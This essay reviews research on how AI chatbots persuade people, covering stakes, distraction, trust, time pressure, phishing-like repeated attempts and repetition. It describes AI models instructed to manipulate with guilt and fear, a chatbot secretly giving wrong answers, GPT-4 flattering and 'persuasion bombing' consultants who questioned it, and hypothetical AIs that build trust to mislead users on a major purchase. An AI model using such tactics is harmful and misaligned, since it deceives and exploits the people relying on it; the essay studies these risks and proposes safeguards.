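The AI was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. In finance, it changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. In health, it had no detectable effect on either action the experimenters measured. When they gave it a goal but didn't tell it to use manipulative tactics, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference for a supplement.

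One possible explanation is that people guard their health more carefully than their money. The design offers a little support for this, because participants chose a health topic that interested them, while the experimenters assigned policies at random. But no one measured how much each decision mattered to the participants, and none of them had more than a few dollars to lose. Akbulut and colleagues point to other explanations. The health cards worked unusually well, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, which left the AI less room to outperform them. Gemini's safety training may also have restrained it on medical subjects, and people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

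In some of the experiments, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. On policy questions, this raised the share of its replies that contained such tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but the AI did not change people's minds more often. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less successful.

A meta-analysis found a different order for health and politics. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants. On average, the two were about equally persuasive, differing by 0.02 standard deviations. The subject alone made no significant difference. When the analysis also accounted for the AI model and whether people could reply to it, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.22 standard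 deviations higher on health than on politics.

That analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit chance patterns. Their search ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which newer models beat champion debaters. They recorded the subject of each study but not how much it mattered to participants, so even if persuasion reliably differed between health and politics, we couldn't tell whether involvement was responsible.

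### Getting people to act

If people take more care when they have to act on an opinion, an AI might change what they say without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this with 14,779 British adults in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026). After talking to an AI for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates. Control groups talked to an AI about a non-political subject, such as recycling.

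The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects on actual behaviour, but signing takes little effort, and the effects on more demanding actions were less impressive. In the first experiment, people gave an extra 8p to the organisation behind the petition. They could also click up to 100 times to raise more money for it, and the AI added an average of only 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer significant when the child-poverty petition was excluded.

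The first experiment is also one of the few to vary a financial stake. It gave participants a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4, which they could donate from. Across all participants, the AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 4.9 percentage points. Among those with the two larger bonuses, it raised donations by 12p, or about 4 percent of their average bonus of £3. These results show no obvious sign that people with more to lose were much harder to persuade, but even the largest bonus was small.

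In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies for the AI and found that the ones that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

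Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.18, which was not significant. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, it was 0.05. The two effects may still be related. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

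The results still pose a problem for the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that attitudes based on careful thought guide behaviour better than other attitudes. Facts should give people something to think about, yet the strategy that relied on them produced the fewest signatures. One reply is that the other strategies aimed directly at getting people to sign, and that a signature given minutes later isn't a good test of whether an attitude will guide behaviour in the long run.

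Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. If prior support is a rough sign of caring about a cause, the AI had less effect on the attitudes of people who cared more, but more effect on whether they signed. Signing fitted their convictions, so the AI didn't have to overcome them.

### From petitions to life-changing decisions

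The table compares the results at lower and higher levels of whatever each study measured.

| Study | What it captures | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Strength of opinion on a topic | AI with personal details clearly beat humans | Odds 64% higher than with humans, but very uncertain |
| Lin and colleagues | Party loyalty and settled views | Support for ballot measure up nearly 15 points among sceptics | Smaller effects in the presidential race |
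| Liu and colleagues | Payment for correct answers | No unpaid group | Accuracy down 15 points when Claude argued for wrong answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Familiarity with the issue | More influence from summaries of benefits | Less influence from benefits; no clear difference for harms |
| Yazan and colleagues | No stake and no prior view | 54–60% of those who approved the experts' budget then rejected it | Not tested |
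| Akbulut and colleagues | Subject of the decision | Importance not measured | AI most effective in finance, least in health |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on petitions | Prior support for the cause | Larger change in attitudes | Larger increase in signing |

The rows measure different things, so we can't combine them into one estimate of how much involvement protects people. Prior opinions seem to make people harder to convert. The evidence on personal stakes is much weaker, because hardly any of these researchers varied the stakes, and those who did used small sums.

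None of these experiments involved anyone deciding whether to have an operation, take out a mortgage or give up a pension. Part of the reason is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't justify causing real harm to measure manipulation, so they used low stakes as an indication of what might happen with higher ones. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a commentary on medical chatbots, warns against applying effect sizes from political debates to health.

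The effects could be smaller for major decisions, because people can take weeks over them and talk to someone they trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that AI's advantage may not hold against human persuaders whom people already know, such as their own doctors. But the effects could also be larger, because people often face such decisions for the first time, with no settled opinion and little idea of how to check what they hear. By then, they may also have relied on the chatbot for advice for years.

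Researchers could learn more without putting anyone at risk by studying decisions where the better option is fairly clear. For example, some workers don't claim the matching pension contributions their employer offers. An experiment could randomly give some of them an AI that argues for claiming the money, and compare people who stand to gain £200 a year with people who stand to gain £5,000. That would show how the size of a real stake affects persuasion by good arguments. Testing whether a large stake also protects people from bad arguments would still be much harder.

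## Can an AI make people think less carefully, and would that help it persuade?

Distracting people often doesn't make them agree more with a persuader, so an AI wouldn't always gain by getting people to pay less attention.

### What distraction does to an argument

Petty, Wells and Brock tested how distraction affects persuasion in 1976. Students listened to a message that argued for higher tuition fees at their own university while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The more often it flashed, the harder it was to think about the message. Distraction made students agree more with weak arguments and less with strong ones.

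This happens because distraction interferes with whatever thoughts a person would otherwise have had. A weak argument mostly prompts objections, so it becomes more persuasive when the listener is too distracted to think of them. Distraction makes a strong argument less persuasive, because the listener would mostly have thought of reasons to agree.

A simple formula shows when inattention is worth inducing. Suppose a fraction *e* of a person's judgment rests on thinking about the arguments, and the rest on how she reacts to the message without thinking about it. If thinking would move her *s* points towards the speaker and her unthinking reaction would move her *k* points, the total change is

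*es* + (1 − *e*)*k*.

The speaker gains by lowering *e* only if *k* is larger than *s*. Suppose a trusted name is worth 3 points to a listener who isn't thinking, and strong arguments are worth 8 points to one who is. If distraction lowers *e* from 0.8 to 0.2, the speaker's effect falls from 7 points to 4. If the arguments are so weak that thinking about them moves the listener 2 points away from the speaker's position, the same distraction turns a loss of 1 point into a gain of 2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why distraction mainly helps a persuader with weak arguments. A chatbot that persuades people with dozens of convincing facts would probably do worse if people paid less attention.

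Caldas, Iglesias and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion at Different Levels of Elaboration*, tried to reduce thinking by tiring people instead. They asked 128 people at a Brazilian university, nearly all of them students, to cross out every letter "e" on a page. Half then repeated the task under awkward new rules, which were supposed to wear down their self-control. Everyone read four arguments for a compulsory final exam. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, and the size of this gap didn't differ detectably between the supposedly tired people and the others (p = 0.43). Whether the exam would start the following year or in six years also made no detectable difference (p = 0.24), so this study also failed to find the effect of involvement that the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

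These failures are weak evidence. Caldas and colleagues did not check whether the task had tired anyone or whether the date had made anyone feel involved. They also cite a 2014 meta-analysis in which tasks of this kind had no clear effect on self-control after correction for small-study bias, so their experiment may show only that crossing out letters isn't very tiring.

### Do distracted people believe or refuse?

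A persuader who distracts people also needs to know *k*, the term in the formula for how people react when they aren't thinking. Psychologists disagree about whether *k* is usually positive.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone argued that people believe a statement as they understand it, and need spare attention to reject it afterwards. Participants played a judge and read two crime reports that moved across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared.

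Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, reports that participants who could concentrate recommended an average of 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Those looking for 5s recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. They had apparently taken in the false statements without managing to reject them.

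Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, could not reproduce the effect of distraction, which, if real, would mean that an AI need only keep people busy while it talks. In their first experiment, 74 students in Brussels heard the crime reports from two speakers and knew that one of them was reading false statements. Half also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements shifted the distracted students' judgments by 0.48 standard deviations and the other students' judgments by 0.57.

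A second experiment, with 43 students, followed the 1993 procedure more closely and again found no significant effect of distraction on judgments. It is a weaker test because the sample was small and the distracted students got only 18 percent of the digit trials right, so some may have largely given up on the digits. But in both experiments the distracting task harmed students' general memory of the reports, which suggests that it did distract them.

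More importantly, false statements swayed the students who could concentrate. They knew which statements were false and had a reason to ignore them, yet they sometimes remembered them as true. The false statements had more effect on the judgments of students who made this mistake more often. A persuader may therefore not need to distract people for false statements to influence them. The effect was weaker when Pantazi and colleagues presented the statements as a list instead of a story, so a coherent account may be harder to reject piece by piece.

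The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people who can't evaluate a message tend to reject it. In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, published in Reason, he compares human communication to an omnivore's diet. Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, so they have little need to judge unfamiliar food. Humans and rats eat nearly anything, and have had to become good at noticing what might poison them. Mercier argues that openness to new information evolved together with the ability to vet it, and that if something disrupts that ability, people fall back on older, more conservative habits and become more stubborn.

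He points out that Chinese captors in the Korean War tried to break down prisoners' ability to reflect, and that only 23 of about 4,400 captured American soldiers chose to go to China. He suspects that none of the 23 had really converted, since they had reason to fear a court martial at home. This is good evidence against the idea that exhausted people will believe anything. It is weaker evidence about ordinary persuasion, because the prisoners were hearing an ideology they had grown up opposing from people who were mistreating them.

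Mercier's more useful objection to Gilbert's experiments is that people accept a statement by default when they have no reason to doubt it. In an earlier experiment, people learned supposed facts about the Hopi language, such as "a ghoren is a jug", which few people have any reason to doubt. They immediately resist a statement like "soft soap is edible" because it clashes with what they know. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world and found support for this. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but mistook true ones for false more often when they were implausible.

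Some philosophers still defend the view that belief comes before evaluation. *Belief*, for example, holds that people often believe a claim before considering its plausibility or source. But whether distraction helps a persuader seems to depend on the claim. It should help when the claim sounds reasonable and the listener knows little about the subject, such as the fees on an investment fund, but much less when she already finds the claim absurd or threatening.

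In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier also argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. A stranger who tires people out may therefore still fail to persuade them, but people may accept what they hear from an adviser they already rely on without much thought.

### Taking a chatbot's word for it

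Thinking about an argument is different from checking its facts. A persuader with convincing but false claims, like the made-up fees sent to the nurse, would want her to think about the claims without checking them. Distracting her from the whole argument would make those claims less persuasive.

Recent research on AI mainly concerns how carefully people check its answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to test for cognitive surrender, the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

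In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In a later experiment, they paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people got right.

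| | Working alone | Chatbot available and right | Chatbot available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Later experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Later experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80 percent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer.

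Judging by the difference between the groups, having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by about 14 points. People consulted it on only about 53 percent of those puzzles. If it made no difference when they didn't consult it, consulting it probably lowered accuracy by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

It is less clear whether these people surrendered. Shaw and Nave count a person as surrendering whenever she consults the chatbot and follows its wrong answer. But some may have checked the answer and missed the mistake, which is easy to do when it is one that people naturally make. Others may have had good reason not to check, since chatbots are usually right about simple arithmetic and nobody in the first experiment lost anything by being wrong.

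The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall detectably as the number of wrong answers rose. According to the sufficiency principle, people stop thinking once they feel sure enough, so a chatbot that makes them feel sure can lead them to stop early, whether or not anyone intends it to.

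### Trust

As a rough rule, checking is worthwhile when the expected loss from an error outweighs the effort of looking for one. This suggests that a persuader can stop people from checking by making an error seem less likely or less serious, or by making checking harder.

The car buyer who saw a 10 percent chance of wasting £20,000 would readily spend £3 to look up the car's history. Now suppose she asks an AI and trusts it enough to put the chance of a mistake at 0.01 percent. Her expected loss falls from £2,000 to £2, so the £3 check no longer seems worth it.

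The £3 check stops being worthwhile only when she thinks the chance of a mistake is below 0.015 percent. To be 95 percent sure of that from experience alone, she would need to see the AI give about 20,000 pieces of advice without an error. But the AI could get her to skip a £150 inspection by bringing her estimate below 0.75 percent. About 400 pieces of advice without an error would justify that, which would take 13 months at one a day.

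The calculation assumes that the AI's record on recipes and train times is a guide to its honesty about cars. That may be reasonable if the AI's errors are random, but the record may be no guide if the AI is trying to sell her a particular car, because earlier accurate answers would help it make the sale. The invented politician similarly relied on his AI's good record when he sided with it against his adviser.

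A fair amount of evidence links people's trust in AI to how much they check its answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following the chatbot when it was wrong. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who used generative AI at work, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more.

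However, neither study varied trust. Shaw and Nave measured it after the puzzles, so people may have reported more trust because they had relied on the chatbot. In the survey, people may have thought less critically because their tasks were easy, and they also had more confidence in the AI on easy tasks. The evidence makes it likely that people scrutinize an AI less when they trust it, but it doesn't show how much an AI could reduce a particular person's scrutiny by winning her trust.

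### Stakes

An AI could also make a decision seem less important. It might describe a ten-year contract as a trial, or tell the car buyer that she can always sell the car again. If she then thinks a mistake would cost her £200 instead of £20,000, a 10 percent chance of a mistake means an expected loss of only £20, so she won't pay £150 for an inspection.

Telling students that the senior exam was ten years away seemed to make them think less carefully, but other researchers, including Caldas and colleagues in Brazil, have had trouble reproducing the effect.

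Shaw and Nave instead raised the stakes. In the later experiment in the table, they offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer and entry into a $20 lottery, and gave them feedback after every puzzle. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those who got neither the payment offer nor the feedback.

This is the best evidence that people can be made to check more, but the money may not have been the cause. The feedback kept showing people that the chatbot could be wrong, so it probably lowered their trust as well. Because the money and the feedback were introduced together, their effects can't be separated. The result also doesn't show that an AI could lower people's concern as easily as an experimenter can raise it.

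The protection was also incomplete. People who had payment and feedback got 64 percent of puzzles right without the chatbot but only 46 percent when it was available and wrong. They scored about 36 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 38 points for the others, and the difference between these gaps was not significant (p = 0.61). Payment and feedback improved people's scores in general but did much less to reduce how far those scores depended on the quality of the AI's advice.

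### The cost of checking

A persuader can make its claims harder to check by setting a deadline, using technical language or making more claims than anyone could look up. Slowing an AI's messages removed its lead over champion debaters, which fits this idea, though the slower AI also made fewer claims.

Shaw and Nave ran another experiment with 485 people, some of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 47 to 33 percent. The limit did not make people more likely to accept bad advice. When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it gave its answer 72 percent of the time with the limit and 75 percent without the limit. When it was right, they gave its answer less often with the limit (67 percent, compared with 80 percent), perhaps partly because some ran out of time.

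Time pressure did make it harder to replace a wrong answer with a right one. In an analysis of all the experiments together, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one 6 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a time limit. They were also more likely to reject its answer and still get the puzzle wrong. Errors of that kind help someone who only wants people to make mistakes, but not someone who wants them to choose one particular car.

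Over time, an AI could also make people less able to check claims. Shaw and Nave mention a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI during endoscopies. After relying on its recommendations, the doctors seemed to perform worse without it. If the same happened with financial or political judgments, checking would slowly become harder for everyone who had stopped practising it. However, the study concerned a visual skill and did not test persuasion.

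Checking an AI's advice can also take more effort because the AI argues back. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and Hila Lifshitz, recorded 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when the consultants questioned GPT-4's advice.

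GPT-4 first responded with more statistics and information to support its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Randazzo says people may accept an answer because they have been persuaded or because the AI has worn them down.

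The study shows that asking a chatbot whether it is right can be a poor way of checking. Each question takes time and produces more material to check. It is less clear whether the consultants thought less carefully or changed their minds as a result. Walsh doesn't report a comparison with consultants who had a more candid AI, or with people defending their own advice. Some of the chatbot's behaviour may also be an ordinary response to the request, because a consultant who asks for a justification should expect more statistics. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may respond differently.

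The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and having a separate AI criticise the first one's answers. This makes sense under the scrutiny rule because it gives people an easy check that the persuader doesn't control. The second AI would need to be independent enough not to share the first one's mistakes or aims.

Of the three approaches, winning trust has the most consistent evidence. There is some evidence that stakes affect checking, but it comes mainly from studies in which experimenters raised the stakes, not ones in which an AI played them down. The evidence on the time and effort of checking is the weakest, because the one experiment that imposed a time limit didn't find that people followed bad advice more often.

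### What the rumour study measured

*Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model* appears to offer much more direct evidence. This 2025 content analysis examined 11,942 comments posted on Chinese platforms about AI-generated rumours, such as a false report that the Hanging Monastery, a temple over 1,000 years old, had collapsed. Two coders classified 90.5 percent of the comments as showing peripheral processing and 9.5 percent as showing central processing. The paper concludes that the realism of AI-generated content reduces people's ability and motivation to think.

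The data can't support that conclusion. They include no comments on rumours created by people, so we don't know whether the figure would have been lower for those. Online comments tend to be short and emotional whatever they are about. Also, nobody measured whether the rumours had changed the commenters' beliefs.

Many of the commenters clearly hadn't been fooled. Three quarters of the peripheral comments expressed emotion, and commenters often demanded that the authorities punish whoever had spread the rumour. One person wrote that AI fakes were terrifying. The coders also classed comments as peripheral if they said that you can't believe anything online or that the writer preferred to wait for an official announcement, even though it is sensible to wait for better evidence that a famous temple has collapsed.

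The close agreement between the two coders shows only that they applied the same definitions. A person can think for ten minutes about whether a video is real and then post an angry sentence. The paper acknowledges that comments aren't a direct measure of thinking and that people who comment may be unusually emotional. To test its claim, researchers would have to show people the same rumour in more and less realistic versions, with strong and weak evidence, and see whether realism made the quality of the evidence matter less.

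### Convenience and intent

People may check an AI's answers less because the AI is convenient, or because it is trying to stop them from checking. The evidence so far is about convenience. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave wrong answers because it was instructed to, but it didn't tell anyone not to check them. GPT-4 defended its advice to the consultants, but nothing in Walsh's account suggests it was trying to make them less attentive. Lifshitz attributes GPT-4's behaviour to a design that encourages people to keep using it.

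The difference matters because convenience can leave people better off. In the first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, a chatbot that was right a fraction *r* of the time would help people overall as long as

25*r* > 14(1 − *r*),

which is true when *r* is more than about 0.36. Most chatbots do far better than that on simple puzzles, so someone who never checked would usually gain.

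A persuader can choose when to give bad advice. It could advise the car buyer well 399 times and badly once, about the £20,000 purchase. Its average accuracy would be excellent, and her decision not to check its advice would have looked sensible until the purchase where bad advice cost her the most.

None of these studies gave an AI the aim of lowering people's attention and then tested whether it succeeded. Akbulut and colleagues came closest with their manipulative version of Gemini, but they didn't measure whether people examined its claims less. The danger that an AI could deliberately make people less attentive is therefore plausible but hasn't been directly demonstrated.

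Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking people to choose between two savings accounts after talking to an AI. Before choosing, people could press a button to see the true interest rates, either by paying a few pence or by waiting a minute. One AI would try to get people to choose the worse account by any means. Another would make the same claims about the accounts and say nothing else. If fewer people pressed the button after talking to the first AI, and more of them chose the worse account, the first AI would have made people less careful and persuaded more of them as a result. Researchers could also count button presses instead of guessing from people's attitudes how hard they had thought.

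### When people become more careful

An AI that talks to people may also make them pay more attention. People reply in a conversation and can raise the objection that matters most to them, which they can't do with a billboard. The experiments that compared conversations with written messages had mixed results, and they can't separate the effects of extra attention from those of extra information. Shaw and Nave also suggest that an AI's answer can prompt more thought when it contradicts what people expect, though they didn't test this.

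People may also resist if they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. According to the Persuasion Knowledge Model, an older theory summarised in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026), people cope with persuasion by using what they know about common tactics and about the person using them. Someone who has met many car salesmen recognises "another buyer is coming at four" as a pressure tactic, but people have had much less time to learn an AI's tactics.

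Warning people doesn't always help. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports that people tend to resist when they are warned that a message will attack their views. But when they are warned that it will be highly persuasive, some people move towards its position before they have heard it. They seem to do this to protect their self-esteem, since giving in later would make them feel gullible. Telling people that AI is almost irresistible could therefore make some of them easier to persuade. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, participants changed their views even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

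A persuader who wants less scrutiny has to hide that aim. If a salesman tells a car buyer not to bother with an inspection, she may decide the car is riskier than she thought and go straight to a mechanic, because an honest seller has little reason to say that. An AI adviser could avoid this by recommending an inspection and offering to go through the car's records for her. She would then feel that someone had checked the car, and would have no obvious reason to check it again.

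## Does a persuader who needs only one weakness win only on unimportant decisions?

An AI that offers to check a car's records has found one way past a careful buyer. If she refuses, it can try flattery, a deadline or a story about a family who love the same model. The single-flaw advantage rests on the idea that something will work eventually. The argument has four premises:

1. A person has many weaknesses that could change her decision.
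2. The persuader can keep trying them.
3. One success is enough.
4. A failed attempt doesn't make the next one less likely to succeed.

Call each weakness a lever, and suppose that each of *n* levers works with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table uses invented numbers to show how scrutiny and persistence affect this chance.

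| Levers | Chance that each one works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 63% |

If careful thought makes each tactic ten times less likely to work, the persuader's chance of success drops from 64 to about 10 percent. But a persuader who can try ten times as many tactics regains almost all of that loss. By this arithmetic, caring about a decision protects someone only if the persuader runs out of tactics or time.

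### Do attempts add up?

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, are a real example of repeated attempts. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, 10 percent of employees clicked on a link in the first month, and more than half had clicked on at least one by the eighth.

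If each of ten emails had an independent 10 percent chance of fooling each employee, 65 percent would have clicked at least once, so the formula is roughly right. The number of people who have ever clicked can't go down, so the figures don't show that people became more susceptible over time, which is how HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing* interprets them.

Some emails also fooled far more people than others. HR Reporter reports click rates of 1.82 percent for a link to update an Outlook password and 30.8 percent for a supposed change to the vacation policy. It would take about 20 emails like the first to fool as many people as the second did. Finding one effective appeal may therefore matter more to a persuader than having many appeals.

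Clicking a link takes a second, and employees may not have thought of it as a decision. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of a company's employees, describes phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge, and reports that rewards didn't make people behave more securely. So phishing supports the single-flaw argument mainly for things people do quickly, because a slower decision, such as moving a pension, gives them more chances to stop.

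### What the formula leaves out

Levers aren't independent. If 90 percent of people resist every lever, and each lever has a 20 percent chance of working on any of the other 10 percent, the average lever still works 2 percent of the time. But fifty levers would succeed with only about 10 percent of people, and five hundred would do no better. Phishing researchers have observed many people who fall for one email after another, so differences between people probably matter a good deal.

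A single check can also block many persuasion tactics. Suppose the nurse won't move her pension until an independent adviser has approved the plan. Flattery, fear or a false deadline might convince her, but she would still need the adviser's approval. If the adviser wrongly approves one bad plan in ten, regardless of how the nurse was persuaded, a persuader with a 64 percent chance of convincing her has only about a 6 percent chance of getting her to move the money. Gaynor makes a similar point about computer security, where defenders can force an intruder to chain several vulnerabilities together.

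Failed attempts can make people suspicious. If the first attempt has a 2 percent chance of working and each failure makes the next one 10 percent less likely to work, the persuader's total chance of success levels off at about 18 percent. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers reacted somewhat like this, growing warier of Claude as the quiz went on.

Suspicion can make an AI much less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that AI models can have motives other than giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48 percent. Also telling them which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

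But halving the strength of each lever wouldn't stop a persistent persuader. If a persuader tries fifty levers that each work 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is still about 40 percent. The warning also came from researchers before the conversation started, whereas people become suspicious of a persuader's failed attempts only if they notice them. An employee who ignores a fake email may never find out it was fake.

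Evidence on whether practice attacks make people more careful is mixed. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that repeated simulations and training halved successful attacks within six months at 20 organisations. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training during the simulations didn't help, and could even make people more susceptible. The San Diego experiment assigned training at random and found that it reduced clicking by only 2 percent. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* suggests the useful part of such training is the regular reminder of the threat, since employees rarely read the lessons.

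People can also wait or ask someone else. Waiting helps if the persuasion fades before they have to act, and much of it did fade in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-ups. Asking others can also help. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let the company spot new phishing campaigns quickly. Such reports work best when an attacker sends many people the same thing. An AI that took a different approach with each person would give coworkers less to recognise.

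### When importance helps

People rarely wait a day or hire an adviser before spending £10, but when a decision is important, a delay, a second opinion or an inspection can be worth the trouble. Each of these safeguards can block many levers at once. Importance can therefore make the levers less independent as well as weaker, and having many levers helps the persuader much less when they are likely to fail together. This is a good reason to expect the single-flaw advantage to be greatest on minor decisions.

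But a decision's importance protects people only if they know it is important and have a check that the persuader doesn't control. The invented politician whose AI turned him against his adviser knew the decision was important, but he had no independent check. When the evidence is mixed, cues can also sway people who care a lot. Hardly any experiments with AI have varied the stakes.

Even someone with a good independent way to check a persuader's claims brings earlier beliefs to the decision, including some she picked up when nothing seemed to depend on them.

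### Learning without paying attention

In *The Impact of Television Advertising*, Krugman (1965), a market researcher, tried to explain why television advertising sold products even though viewers rarely felt persuaded. He suggested that viewers who don't care about a product have no reason to resist, and that repetition gradually changes which of its qualities they think of first. They might come to see a brand mainly as modern instead of reliable, without thinking it any less reliable. The change shows when they choose a product in a shop, and their stated attitude may not change until after they have bought it.

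The nurse could learn something similar from a chatbot that mentions growth whenever investment funds come up. Years later, she might begin a pension decision by asking which option will grow more instead of which is safer, and studying every figure carefully wouldn't correct that starting point.

Krugman was giving a speech, not reporting an experiment. Part of his evidence was that people best remember the first and last advertisements in a series, as they do with nonsense material. That doesn't show that unnoticed learning determines what they buy. He also doubted that advertisers' usual skills would help much in a presidential campaign, where people are more involved, but he noted that many people may not feel involved in socially important subjects.

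There is much better evidence that repetition makes claims seem true. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for bias from small studies, it found that people rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.47 when people had only read or heard the statements the first time, but 0.10 when they had judged whether each one was true. The first encounter therefore seems to matter most, and people may not know then that they will ever use the claim.

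Raising the stakes after people have seen a claim may not protect them from its influence. In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) briefly showed 321 people statements such as "The first windmills were built in Persia." They then asked people to judge whether these and some new statements were true, and offered some of them up to €12 for correct answers. People called 63 percent of the repeated statements true, and 51 percent of the new ones. Payment made no clear difference to this gap, although the people who could earn the most took longer to answer than those who earned nothing extra.

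Knowing that a claim comes from an advertiser doesn't seem to help much either. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, labelled some product claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. Repeated claims seemed truer than new ones under both labels. The effect disappeared in a second experiment, where people judged whether each claim was true as they first read it.

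An AI that talks to someone every day can repeat a claim many times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that more repetition made the statements seem truer. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found this effect after a month. Strong convictions may not prevent the effect, since *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it among people who disagree with the claims.

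Most of these studies of repetition used obscure facts that people had no firm view about. Repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable, and Ye and colleagues found an effect of only 0.17 for news headlines. The experiments measured how true a claim seemed but didn't test whether that affected a major decision. Still, a claim about a fund's fees is plausible and hard for most people to judge, so repetition should make it more believable.

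### When people forget who told them

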